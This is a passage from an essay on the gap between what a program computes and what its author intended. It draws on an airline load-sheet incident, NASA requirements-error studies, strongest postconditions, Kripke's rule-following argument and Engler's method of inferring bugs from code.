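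On 10 July, the flight dispatcher and a systems manager noticed that the load sheet for the first flight after the upgrade listed a woman as a child, and a check found two more. Nobody filed a safety report. The airline set up teams to go through the next day's bookings each day and change "Miss" to "Ms" for adults, and it asked check-in staff to watch for women listed as children.

On 17 July the programmers added software that made the change automatically, but only for passengers who had not yet checked in. The teams did not work over the weekend, and online check-in for the flight opened early on Monday 20 July, 24 hours before departure. A programmer was also modifying the automatic correction that day, which may have stopped it from working. Three flights left the next morning with wrong load sheets.

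To change the title only for adult women, the software must have had some other way to identify them, so the booking system probably already held better evidence of age than the title. The AAIB does not discuss this. The flight plan, which the airline prepares separately, was another source of evidence. It predicted 29 children, while the load sheet listed 65.

The pilots noticed that the load sheet was 1,606 kg lighter than the flight plan. The commander recalled thinking that the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had been cancelling and changing trips at short notice before the airline stopped flying. The pilots also checked the fuel for taxiing and the baggage weights, which the airline had worked out in an unusual way. After a short discussion they accepted the load sheet.

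The crew's reasoning was not careless. Of the 1,606 kg, the error caused 1,244 kg, and the other 362 kg was an ordinary difference between a forecast and a real load. Someone used to such differences can easily mistake an error for part of one. The airline's limit for last-minute changes was 500 kg, which fifteen misclassified women would have been enough to exceed. Had the crew identified the error, the airline's rules would therefore have required a new load sheet.

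The error did no harm because the crew had allowed for a 5-knot tailwind when the air was calm. With the correct weight, the take-off speeds would have been one knot higher and the thrust setting 88.9% instead of 88.3%, but in calm air 88.2% was enough.

Afterwards the airline had a staff member check the titles every day and compared the result with the expected passenger loads. It also reminded ground staff to look out for women listed as "Miss" or as children. On 24 July it adopted a formal procedure for checking bookings. It also upgraded the system that produces the load sheets.

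### How often the fault lies above the code

Two incidents aren't enough to tell how common such gaps are. The study most often cited on the question, Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), examined software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each error from the faulty code to a human mistake, and from that mistake to a weakness in how the project worked.

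In about half of these errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software had a function but performed it wrongly. In others an operation was missing, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. A third group had a wrong value in a condition or a limit, like the boundary errors in the museum example, and 73% of these were related to safety.

Misunderstood requirements were the main cause of all these kinds of error. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that arose from misunderstood requirements, which were only some of the 209. When software and other parts of the spacecraft failed to work together, the usual cause was poor communication between teams, often between programmers and the systems engineers who knew how the hardware behaved. Errors unrelated to safety more often began in the design stage.

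These results come from two related projects and from errors that testing caught before launch, but later work at NASA is consistent with them. NASA (2013) describes an internal review that traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do, rather than to coding errors. Prokop, an engineer at the agency, restates Lutz's finding and adds that 40% of a set of 55 aerospace software failures involved missing code, a category that includes missing requirements. According to NASA's 2023 bulletin on these failures, only 18% belonged to the software discipline.

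Aerospace projects may well have more errors in their requirements than ordinary software projects, because their programs depend on so many physical devices. They also keep better records, so their errors are easier to trace.

Some of Lutz's recommendations would have applied directly to the two aircraft. One is to require checks on input data, and a program can flag a rise from 29 expected children to 65. Another is to model the values that could occur, not only those the rules allow. The 18-knot tailwind at Warsaw was outside the A320's limits, but the braking software still had to handle the landing.

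## Why checks inside the program cannot reveal the gap

The airline's staff found the error in the check-in software because they noticed that a passenger listed as a child was a woman. They were comparing the software's answer with something outside the program, which an internal check cannot do.

Suppose that two programmers, Anna and Ben, each write `is_weekend`, and that their code is identical down to the comment "True on Saturday and Sunday". Anna numbers the days from Monday as 0, so Anna's function is correct for every day. Ben numbers them from Monday as 1, so Ben's function puts Friday in the weekend. The argument against internal checks then runs as follows:

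1. The verdict of an internal check depends only on the program, its statements about itself and its runs.
2. All of these are the same for Anna and Ben.
3. The check therefore returns the same verdict on both functions.
4. Anna's function is right and Ben's is wrong.
5. So the verdict is mistaken about one of them, unless the check returns "don't know" for both.

More computing power would not help. A week has only seven days, so a check can easily list every answer that `is_weekend` gives, and the list will be the same for Anna and Ben. No general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop, but that difficulty comes from the computation involved.

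Real programs can be in the same position. The leap-year test "divisible by 4" is right for a historian dating letters by the Julian calendar but wrong for someone forecasting pensions past 2100.

Pressey (2019) argues in *Some Notes on Proving Programs Correct* that a program can be correct or incorrect only with respect to a set of requirements, though some developers imagine that programs could be sorted into correct and incorrect without one. With no requirements, every program is "vacuously correct".

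*Program Specification* (Morgan, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Brian Randell, who holds that systems always come in threes: the system, its environment, and a "judgemental system" that decides whether the first has failed. Different judges may disagree about the same system, as Anna and Ben would about `is_weekend`.

### A specification that any program meets

Anyone who has a program can also write a specification that it is certain to meet, by describing what the program does. Take the museum that lets in children under 12 for free, and suppose that everyone else pays 10 pounds:

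```python
fee = 10
if age <= 12:
    fee = 0
```

The *strongest postcondition* of a program is the most exact statement that is guaranteed to be true when it finishes. Lecture notes from EPFL, a Swiss university, define it as a set of states, where a state is the values of all the variables at one moment:

sp(P, r) = {s′ | ∃s. s ∈ P ∧ (s, s′) ∈ r}

Here P is the set of states in which the program may start, and r is the set of pairs (s, s′) such that the program can end in s′ if it starts in s. The formula gives every end state that the program can reach from a state in P.

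For the museum's code, assume at the start that `age` is a whole number and at least 0. After the first line, `fee` is also 10. If the age is 12 or less, the program goes on to the third line, which replaces the 10 with 0. Otherwise it skips that line and the fee stays at 10. The strongest postcondition joins the two cases:

(0 ≤ age ≤ 12 and fee = 0) or (age > 12 and fee = 10)

*Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) similarly defines a conditional as the union of its branches, each restricted to the inputs that satisfy its condition.

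*Strongest Postcondition* (Podelski and Heizmann, 2017) explains that a program meets a required postcondition if the program's strongest postcondition entails it. Every statement entails itself, so the code above meets the specification derived from it. The museum's own rule is "(0 ≤ age < 12 and fee = 0) or (age ≥ 12 and fee = 10)". The derived specification doesn't entail this rule, because a 12-year-old who pays nothing satisfies the specification but breaks the rule. The method therefore finds the error once someone supplies the museum's rule, but it can never find the error with a rule taken from the code. If a programmer changes `<=` to `<`, the derived specification changes too, and the new code meets it just as the old code met the old one.

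The derivation relies on the fact that the program does not change `age`. If the code overwrote `age`, the end state would no longer show which visitor got which fee, so the specification would also have to record the original value. Meyer and Weber avoid the problem by defining a postcondition as a relation between start states and end states.

The result holds for programs in general. In *Programming Without Refining* (2018), a program is correct for a specification if and only if the function it computes refines the specification, which roughly means that it returns an acceptable answer wherever the specification demands one. Every function refines itself, so every program is correct for the specification given by its own function. The same paper also compares partly correct programs, and one is more correct than another for every specification only if it refines the other. If both programs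 always return an answer, one can refine the other only if they compute the same function. Ranking `age < 12` above `age <= 12` therefore requires a specification, and the ranking reverses if the museum decides to let in 12-year-olds.

In *Bugs*, a message to an online discussion group, Kilgallen (1997) jokingly offered to show that any program was free of bugs, if allowed to write the specification afterwards. For example, a program whose answers changed from run to run could be specified as a pseudo-random number generator.

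Specifications derived from code are useful when the program's existing behaviour is the standard. Gannod (1998) used strongest postconditions to build "as-built" specifications of old software, partly because its users relied on what it already did. Such a specification can show whether a later change alters that behaviour. Regression tests serve the same purpose, and like derived specifications, they cannot show whether the original behaviour was what the author meant.

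Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this weakness. They put small faults into the code of 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8–17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the original, so they would fail once someone fixed the fault. Only 2.4–4.8% exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the original. The rest gave the same result on both versions.

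In one case from SciPy, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error.

Charoosaei and colleagues used artificial faults, selected for being hard to catch, so the percentages would differ for ordinary mistakes. With any sample, though, tools of this kind accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given, so no accepted test can expose a fault in that code. The few tests that did expose a fault were still failing when the model ran out of attempts, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

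### Ladkin's refrigerator

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove how a physical machine will behave. In 1995 Peter Ladkin replied that a refrigerator was a counterexample.

Ladkin specified that the refrigerator must not both have and lack a certain property. This is a logical truth, so everything satisfies it, and the proof that the refrigerator meets it takes one line. The refrigerator failed Ladkin's second specification, that it keep things cold.

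Whether the refrigerator is correct must depend on the specification as well as the refrigerator. If correctness were a property of the refrigerator alone, the refrigerator would be both correct and incorrect, which is impossible.

Ladkin's specification is a logical truth, which is the weakest kind of specification because every system meets it. At the other extreme, a program's strongest postcondition is the most demanding specification that the program meets. The program also meets every specification that its strongest postcondition entails. A proof that it meets one of these is informative only if somebody wanted the program to meet that one.

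Correctness can be seen as a relation between a system and a specification. Ladkin preferred to count the specification as part of the system, because engineers may reason that if a system failed and its hardware worked, its software must be at fault. This overlooks the possibility that the software met its specification and the specification was wrong. If the specification is part of the system, the same reasoning leads to the right conclusion, that either the software or the specification was at fault. On both accounts, a person who has only the hardware and the code cannot judge whether the system is correct, because they also need the specification.

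A check against a specification can find some errors, but the specification may itself be wrong. In *Correctness by Construction*, a message to a mailing list, Ladkin (2020) imagines a client who wants protection against fires and explosions, and a developer who specifies that "within 0.5 seconds, all flammable entities should be ignited". A system built to that specification would blow up the site, yet it would count as correct if correctness meant compliance with requirements, which Ladkin calls anomalous.

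### Consistency in logic

Logicians have a similar problem with axioms. A theory is a set of axioms, and it is consistent if no contradiction follows from them. Kurt Gödel proved that a theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is consistent exactly when some interpretation makes all its axioms true. That interpretation may differ from the one the theory's author had in mind.

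Suppose someone wants to describe "less than" for numbers and writes two axioms: nothing is less than itself, and if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c. The axioms are consistent, but they are also true if "is less than" means "is an ancestor of". Further axioms would exclude family trees. But no set of first-order axioms, however large, describes only the whole numbers, because another structure, with extra elements, always fits the axioms.

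The code and comment of `is_weekend` are consistent in the same way. Under Anna's interpretation, 0 stands for Monday, so the function returns true on Saturday and Sunday, as the comment states. Ben's interpretation makes the comment false, but a search for contradictions stops before considering it, because one interpretation on which the code and comment agree is enough to show that they are consistent.

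The comparison is imperfect because a theory can be true of many different structures, while a program that always gives the same answer to the same input computes exactly one function. The code of `is_weekend` leaves open what the numbers stand for. In the museum's code, even the meaning of `age` is clear, and the only open question is which function the museum wanted.

Inconsistent axioms are a separate danger. Meyer and Weber quote Dijkstra, who was fairly relaxed about axioms that might contradict each other and thought the worst outcome was talking about "an empty universe". They object that people use formal methods to prevent disasters like the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Their objection is good because anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that an unsafe machine is safe. A proof of consistency removes that danger but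 doesn't show whether the axioms describe the right thing.

### Errors that do produce a contradiction

Many errors do show up inside a program. They involve two statements that cannot both hold:

| Error | One statement | The other statement |
|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | A function's first line declares that it returns text | Its last line returns True or False |
| Violated assertion | `assert fee > 0`, which stops the program if the fee is 0 | An earlier line sets the fee to 0 for children |
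| Conflicting requirements | Children under 12 enter free | Every visitor over 10 pays |

A computer can find each of these without any information about what the museum wants, but it cannot tell which statement to change. The assertion may date from a time when children paid, in which case the code is right. If both statements contain the same mistake, they agree, so the computer finds no conflict.

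In Meyer and Weber's theory, a program has a precondition, the set of inputs it accepts, and a postcondition, which links inputs to acceptable results. They call a program "buggy" only if it accepts an input for which the postcondition allows no result, as when a program for real square roots accepts negative numbers. Their repair, called trimming, removes such inputs from the precondition. The trimmed square-root program has no bugs in their sense, but its author may have wanted an error message for negative numbers, or an answer in complex numbers.

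An essay on the website Marginalia shows how few mistakes cause a clash. It starts with a function that takes a whole number n and returns two whole numbers, A and B, whose product is n, with A no greater than B. For n = 2, one program returns −2 and 2147483647. Their product is 2 on a computer whose 32-bit arithmetic wraps around when a number gets too large, so the answer meets every stated requirement, though nobody would accept it.

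The essay adds requirements as such surprises turn up. One is that A must be the lowest prime factor of n. For n = 7 this makes A equal to 7 and B equal to 1, which breaks the rule that A is no greater than B. Logic alone can reveal this contradiction, whereas the bad answer for 2 was noticed only because a person found it strange. According to the essay, most bugs are like the bad answer for 2, and people invent the requirement after the code has surprised them. The essay gives no count to support "most", though the counts of missing conditions and missing requirements in earlier sections are consistent with it.

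### When the program contains traces of the intention

The argument about Anna and Ben assumes that their programs are identical, but programmers who mean different things often write different code. Ben might have defined a constant, `FRIDAY = 5`, and a check could then find that the result of `is_weekend(FRIDAY)` contradicts it. A log of real runs would also help. The function gives both programmers the same answers, but its users choose the inputs, so Ben's log would contain 7s and no 0s, and Anna's would contain 0s and no 7s.

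Strictly, the argument still applies to each new version. Someone could call Saturday `FRIDAY`, as a joke or by mistake, and a check that relied on the name would be wrong about their program. But such people are rare, so the check would usually be right. The argument therefore shows that no internal check can be right about every possible author. How often a check would be wrong in practice depends on how much the program reveals about its likely author. This leaves aside Saul Kripke's doubt about whether anything settles what a person means by a rule.

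A check needs knowledge from outside the program before it can use a name as evidence. It has to connect `FRIDAY` with the day before Saturday and rely on the assumption that programmers usually choose names that fit. A language model acquires this kind of knowledge in training, so it can use outside knowledge even when its only input is the code.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested how far language models can use such clues. They gave four models a function and a test for it and asked whether the test's assertion, its statement of the expected result, was correct. The models were 6 to 16 percentage points less likely to accept a correct assertion if the function contained a fault, because the faulty code biased their verdicts towards its actual behaviour.

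In another experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the descriptive names in the tests with meaningless ones. Accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points, depending on the model and what else it received. All four models are now old and were often wrong even with good names, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The results still show that names carry some information about what a programmer meant, and that code can mislead a model that relies on it.

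Records of what the author meant help reveal the gap only if they were not derived from the code. If Ben's colleague writes a comment by describing the function, the comment will match whatever the function does. The tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from faulty code had the same problem.

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Nasir U. (2026) gave five language models a written requirement but no code, and asked for a program that would decide whether an output was right. For ten real bugs in a Java library, the programs' judgments were closer to the requirement than to the behaviour of the software under test, although the results varied a lot between models and bugs. The sample is small, and Ma and Nasir U. wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with its repaired version, so they already knew which behaviour was wrong.

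## What settles which function a program is supposed to compute

Ma and Nasir U. could tell which behaviour of the Java library was wrong because they had the repaired code. Without a repaired version, the standard for correct behaviour has to come from what the program's author meant. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked whether any fact settles what a person means, and extended the question to machines.

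### Plus and quus

Suppose that Clara has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that this is wrong, because the function she has always meant by "plus" is really quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 68 quus 57 is 5. Clara's past answers don't count against the sceptic, because plus and quus agree whenever both numbers are below 57. Everyone has only added numbers up to some size, so the sceptic can raise the same doubt about anybody by moving the threshold.

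Kripke considers the suggestion crazy but asks which fact about Clara makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows that Clara's memory and arithmetic are perfect, so more careful calculation won't help. Clara might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out 68 marbles, then 57 more, and then counting the whole heap, but the sceptic can ask what she meant by "counting".

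Programmers can get into the same regress. The University of Washington's *Reasoning about Programs* gives the example of explaining to a two-year-old a request for a program that "takes two numbers and prints their sum". The child asks what "print" means, and then what a computer screen is.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever Clara thinks, but it is the right answer to "68 + 57" only if she means addition by the plus sign. The sceptic disputes only the second kind of correctness.

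A program differs from Clara in one important way, because anyone who wants a computer to quadd has to write the rule down:

```python
def plus(x, y):
    if x < 57 and y < 57:
        return x + y
    return 5
```

This function passes all 57 × 57 = 3,249 tests on pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Anyone who can read Python can see from the code that it returns 5 for 68 and 57, but Clara has no such code for the sceptic to read.

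### Breakdowns

Kripke aimed his argument about machines at functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a running program. He published the argument only as a long footnote, and Burgess (2016) reconstructs it in *Kripke on Functionalism* from a transcript of a 1984 lecture.

No physical machine can multiply every pair of numbers, because its memory is limited and it eventually wears out. Everything it ever does is therefore compatible with both multiplication and "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below N and 0 for anything larger. N is a number the machine will never reach. Burgess suggests a power of 10 greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Ordinary computers can multiply numbers larger than that, but for any computer we can choose an N with too many digits for its memory.

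A machine breaks down when it fails to do what it should, which depends on the program it should be running. The same event can be a fault in a multiplying machine and correct behaviour in a nultiplying one. Malfunctioning is a relation between a machine and a particular program, not a physical property like mass. So saying that the machine would always give the product if it never broke down doesn't settle which function it is supposed to compute.

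Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the problem as circular. To say which function a machine computes, we have to idealize it by ignoring its breakdowns, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns unless we already know the function.

With ordinary machines, we can ask the designer what function the machine is supposed to compute. Kripke points out that a designer might even have wanted the wires to melt. A reader of Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) gives the example of a fuse, which does its job by blowing.

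Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that physics can settle which function a program is supposed to compute without a designer. In Stabler's example, a wire receives a series of voltage pulses and passes them on. The wire computes the identity function, whose output equals its input, because physical laws guarantee that n pulses in would give n pulses out if the wire operated normally for long enough.

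In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) supposes that the wire can carry at most 10 pulses and transmits nothing when it receives more. It could be an identity device with a limit, or a perfect device for "quidentity", which returns n up to 10 and 0 above that. For a quidentity device, transmitting nothing above 10 is normal operation. Ramos-Díaz therefore agrees with Buechner that Stabler's use of "normal" already assumes which function the wire computes.

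Ramos-Díaz's own formula returns n only when n is below 10, so it gives 0 for an input of 10, but the wire would transmit 10 pulses. This looks like the museum's boundary error again, and a reader can correct it because the rest of the article makes the intention clear.

Stabler could list the normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a range of temperatures. But somebody has to choose those conditions, and a person who wanted a quidentity device would choose different ones. The circularity objection therefore seems right if we may use only physical facts.

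Asking the designer which function a program should compute turns a question about the machine into a question about a person. Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in a calculator, which then shows 3,419 for 41 × 83 instead of 3,403. Every particle in the calculator has obeyed the laws of physics, so the result is wrong only relative to the question the user had in mind. We could describe 3,419 as the right answer to some other question.

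But then something must make it true that the user was asking for a product. The physical facts about the user's brain seem to fit more than one idealized question, just as Clara's past answers fit both plus and quus. One reply is that engineers' models never match the world perfectly either, yet bridges still stand. That may be a good reason not to worry in practice, but it doesn't identify the fact that Kripke's sceptic asked for.

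### What the code settles without its author

The modest claim is that a program's text and the definition of its language determine which function it computes, and that what someone intended matters only to whether the program has a bug. This is easy to confuse with the strong claim that even the function depends on how someone interprets the machine.

Circuits give the strong claim some support. Several of Feser's readers objected that an engineer could inspect the wiring and see what a machine computes. Another replied that the wiring doesn't show what the voltages stand for. Take a component that outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high:

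| Input A | Input B | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | True, true → true | False, false → false |
| High | Low | Low | True, false → false | False, true → true |
| Low | High | Low | False, true → false | True, false → true |
| Low | Low | Low | False, false → false | True, true → true |

If high means true, the component computes "and". If low means true, it computes "or".

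Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, shows how easily a physical system can be interpreted as computing. Turner imagines stones in four colours that change colour as the temperature changes during a sunny day. With a suitable code, their changes exactly match those of a small computer memory, so the sunshine appears to be storing 0s and 1s. Nobody would call the stones a computer, and Turner explains that this is because nobody made or adopted them for that purpose. According to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), natural systems have no map fixed in advance from physical states to the variables of a computation.

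Programs do come with such a map, because they belong to a language. Turner argues that the language's definition, not the hardware, fixes what a program means. If the hardware did, 13 × 74 could be 16 on a faulty computer that output 16, and every computer would automatically be correct.

The plus sign can compute different functions in different languages. Python sets no upper limit when adding whole numbers. In C, adding two unsigned 32-bit numbers starts again from 0 after 4,294,967,295, so adding 1 to that number gives 0. The definition of C requires this result, so it isn't a malfunction. If the programmer wanted ordinary addition, the program's disagreement set contains every pair with a sum of 4,294,967,296 or more.

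The modest claim is enough to explain the gap between implemented and intended concepts. Anna and Ben both wrote `is_weekend` in Python, so they agree about what `day >= 5` computes, but they number the days differently. Someone who accepts the strong claim can add that Python's definition is itself an interpretation of the hardware, but Anna and Ben share that interpretation, and Ben's function still counts Friday as a weekend day.

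The gap would disappear if the sceptic were right about people, because then Ben would not have meant anything by "weekend". Kripke rejects that conclusion as "insane and intolerable". In the solution he draws from Wittgenstein, we credit people with a meaning when their use of a word agrees with ours often enough and they take part in a practice of correction. Meaning in this sense is enough for the gap to exist. Ben means Saturday and Sunday by "weekend" in this sense, since he would stop counting Friday as soon as a colleague mentioned it.

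The function includes no way to withdraw an answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) similarly argues that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while an AI model under test has only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

### How a definition comes to govern a program

If the standard comes from people, they must somehow attach it to the program. Turner's *Computational Intention* explains this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 12 and 18 it is 6. As a piece of mathematics, this definition is not about any program. It becomes a specification when someone gives it authority over one, such as this version of Euclid's method:

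```python
def gcd(x, y):
    r = x % y
    while r != 0:
        x = y
        y = r
        r = x % y
    return y
```

Turner contrasts this with someone who finds the program on a scrap of paper, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. The same definition now serves as a theory of the program, so any mismatch counts against the definition.

The greatest common divisor of 12 and 0 is 12, since every number divides 0. On this input, the program crashes because it tries to divide by 0. Someone who treats the definition as a specification might add a line to handle 0, while the finder would note that the program works only when the second number isn't 0. The crash doesn't violate Turner's formal condition, which covers only the answers that a program returns.

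The two roles can follow one another. Analysts who interview clients first build a theory of what the clients want, and they revise it whenever a client disagrees. Once the theory stops changing, the developers use it as the standard for the program. Turner borrows Wittgenstein's phrase to describe this change, in which an empirical statement is "hardened into a rule". The rule can still be a poor account of what the clients wanted, as it was for the telephone app that blocked numbers on a list.

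### Malfunction or bad design

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) ask in *On malfunctioning software* whether software can malfunction. They distinguish two ways for an artefact to go wrong. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can expect of its type, like a car's starter motor with missing teeth. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and can burn the user.

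They argue that a single copy of a program can do neither, because all copies follow the same instructions. If one copy performs worse than the others, the fault lies in the hardware or in some other software. Suppose a programmer wants to calculate x × y but writes x + y by mistake. Every copy then adds correctly, and the fault is in the design. For whole numbers, x + y equals x × y only when both numbers are 0 or both are 2, so a programmer who tested only 2 and 2 would miss the mistake.

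A 2008 update to the video game *EVE Online* used a file called `boot.ini`, which is also the name of a file the operating system needs to start. Thousands of computers would not start afterwards, but no copy of the update was defective compared with the rest.

Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole program, as opposed to one copy, can misfunction in a loose sense when compared with another program for the same job. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types in English, then switches to a language written from right to left and indents the text. OpenOffice Writer does not restart, so the side effect is avoidable. If Word were the only word processor, they would compare it with a possible one that met the same general requirements.

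This is partly a proposal about words, and people will no doubt go on saying that their software has malfunctioned. The useful part is the advice about where to look for the fault. The copy of the check-in software at Birmingham was not damaged, so reinstalling it would have led to the same load sheet.

A weakness of this argument is that Floridi and colleagues judge each copy against x + y, the function its own code computes, and no program can fail that test. To call the design wrong, they have to compare it with x × y, and that standard comes from what the programmer wanted.

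Buechner later extended Kripke's argument to ordinary computers in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018). The paper allows users to stipulate the function too, but leaves open which users may do so and what they must know.

### Intentions with gaps

So far the intended concept has had an answer for every input that mattered, but real intentions often leave some of those inputs undecided. For example, every integer divides 0, so 0 and 0 have no greatest common divisor. By the definition, any answer a program returns for them is wrong, though presumably nobody intended that. Python's `math.gcd` returns 0, a sensible convention that doesn't follow from the definition.

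In a footnote, Floridi and colleagues consider what happens if the people who wrote Word's requirements overlooked the sequence that makes it restart. Once someone reports the restart, the developers repair the program, add the case to the requirements and write a test for it. It is natural to say that the restart was always a mistake, because nobody wants a word processor to do that. This is a less natural thing to say about `is_weekend(9)`, whose author had no reason to prefer False to an error message.

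Other intentions are vague. The museum's sign offers free entry to "adults over 65". A visitor aged 65 and a half might reasonably expect to get in free, but `age > 65` is false for that visitor if the code records ages in whole years. The manager may never have considered this case.

When an intention leaves some inputs open, let S be the set of inputs it settles. The disagreement set then has a definite part, {x ∈ S : P(x) ≠ I(x)}, and every input outside S is a possible addition. For older visitors to the museum, the definite part is empty and 65-year-olds are the possible addition. If the manager decides that 65-year-olds should get in free, the code becomes wrong for them. There is probably no answer to whether it was already wrong before that decision.

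Asking what the manager would decide after careful thought may not fill the gaps, because the decision could depend on what the manager hears first. A complaint from a pensioner might lead to one rule and a look at the museum's accounts to the other, and the manager might then defend whichever rule they had chosen against every later objection. In that case, the original intention doesn't determine which rule the program should follow.

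Intentions can also rest on mistakes. A programmer might sincerely believe that every fourth year is a leap year and write `year % 4 == 0`. The code always matches that belief, but in 1900 and 2100 it fails the programmer's wider aim of following the calendar. We can decide which of the two counts as the intention by asking which one the programmer would give up on learning that they conflict. Nearly everyone would give up the belief, as the programmers of the check-in system gave up the assumption that "Miss" means a child.

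Some people keep a wrong rule on purpose. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year because its makers wanted its dates to match those of Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet with the same error.

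## Evidence of what the author meant

Excel accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, to stay compatible with Lotus 1-2-3. A tester who knew only the calendar would report this as a bug. Any method for finding where a program departs from its author's intention needs information about that intention, and the information has to come from a person. The methods differ in how the person supplies it. A programmer may have left it in the code years ago, a second programmer may write the same program again, a tester may write down the expected answers, or the author may answer questions about particular results.

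### Traces in the code

Ben, whose `is_weekend` wrongly includes Friday, could have recorded how he numbers the days. In Python, he could define an integer type called `IsoDay` for the international standard in which Monday is 1, and begin the function with `def is_weekend(day: IsoDay)`. A type checker would then reject a call that passes a plain integer. It would still accept `day >= 5`, because the annotation doesn't state which days make up the weekend, but a colleague who knows the standard could see the mistake at once.

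A rule that appears twice gives a computer more evidence of what the author meant. Suppose the museum's ticket desk uses `age < 12` and its website uses `age <= 12`. If the museum wants one rule, at least one of these is wrong, and a program can find the conflict without any information about the museum.

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) applied this idea to the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. They thought the biggest obstacle to finding bugs was knowing which rules to check, because thousands of developers had shaped the rules of Linux and hardly anyone had written them down. Their tools therefore infer "beliefs" from the code, meaning facts that its programmer must or may have assumed.

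The beliefs implied by a piece of code can contradict each other. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. A null pointer holds no valid address, so following it can crash the system. One Linux driver checked whether the pointer `card` was null and, if it was, printed an error message that included a value fetched by following `card`. The check makes sense only if `card` can be null, and the message works only if it isn't, so the code is wrong whatever its author wanted.

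Other beliefs are guesses from habit. If programmers follow a call to one function with a call to another in 999 places out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the exception is probably a bug. If it happens once, it is probably a coincidence. Engler and colleagues ranked possible errors by

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

where n is the number of places where the rule could apply and e is the number where the code follows it. A rule that holds in 999 places out of 1,000 scores about 10.4, one that holds in 9 out of 10 scores 0, and one that holds in 1 out of 3 scores about −3.3. A person then reads down the list and stops when too many of the alarms turn out to be false.

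| Type of error | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or pointless checks for null pointers | 205 | 40 |
| Missing checks for a null result from a function that can fail | 195 | 37 |
| Unsafe use of addresses supplied by ordinary programs | 35 | at least 19 |
| Use of memory after releasing it | 23 | 11 |
| A missing second step, such as unlocking after locking | 23 | 11 |

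One piece of code can reveal an error in another. For example, Linux had 57 routines that did the same job for different devices. Of these, 55 treated one input as an untrusted address and copied the data with special precautions. The other two followed the address directly, which opened a security hole.

Engler and colleagues also used function names as clues. Checking every function to see whether it releases memory would have taken too long, so they checked only functions whose names contained words like "free" or "dealloc". They call such clues "latent specifications".

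The method depends on the majority being right. If every copy of the museum's rule wrongly reads `age <= 12`, the tool reports nothing because no copy differs. If a hundred copies read `age <= 12` and only one has the correct `age < 12`, the tool reports the correct one as a possible bug. Engler and colleagues accept this risk, remarking that "Programmers are usually right".

Copying code makes shared mistakes more likely, though. One programmer's mistake of using memory after releasing it appeared in seven places, and the same failure to release a lock appeared in five drivers. The tools caught these errors because correct uses were still much more common elsewhere.

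In a commercial system, four pieces of code checked whether a function called `GetFrame` had failed, although by then it never returned at all. An early version could fail, and programmers kept copying the old check after the function changed. The four checks agreed with each other, but the rule they followed was out of date.

Engler and colleagues had not written Linux or OpenBSD, and they warned that they could mistake unusual but correct code for an error. They sent almost all of their findings to the main developers, who fixed many of them.

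### Independent versions

Copies of a rule inside one program often come from the same person. Separate programmers can instead each write the whole program from the same specification, and a computer can run all the versions and take the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates this proposal to 1978 and identifies cost as the main obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one.

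Safety engineers have used simple forms of the idea. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals and turned the signals red when their outputs differed.

Let D₁ and D₂ be the disagreement sets of two versions of a program that answers yes or no, meaning the inputs on which each version departs from the intended concept. If both versions are wrong about an input, they give the same answer, because only one wrong answer is available. Comparing their answers therefore reveals exactly the inputs that belong to one set but not both.

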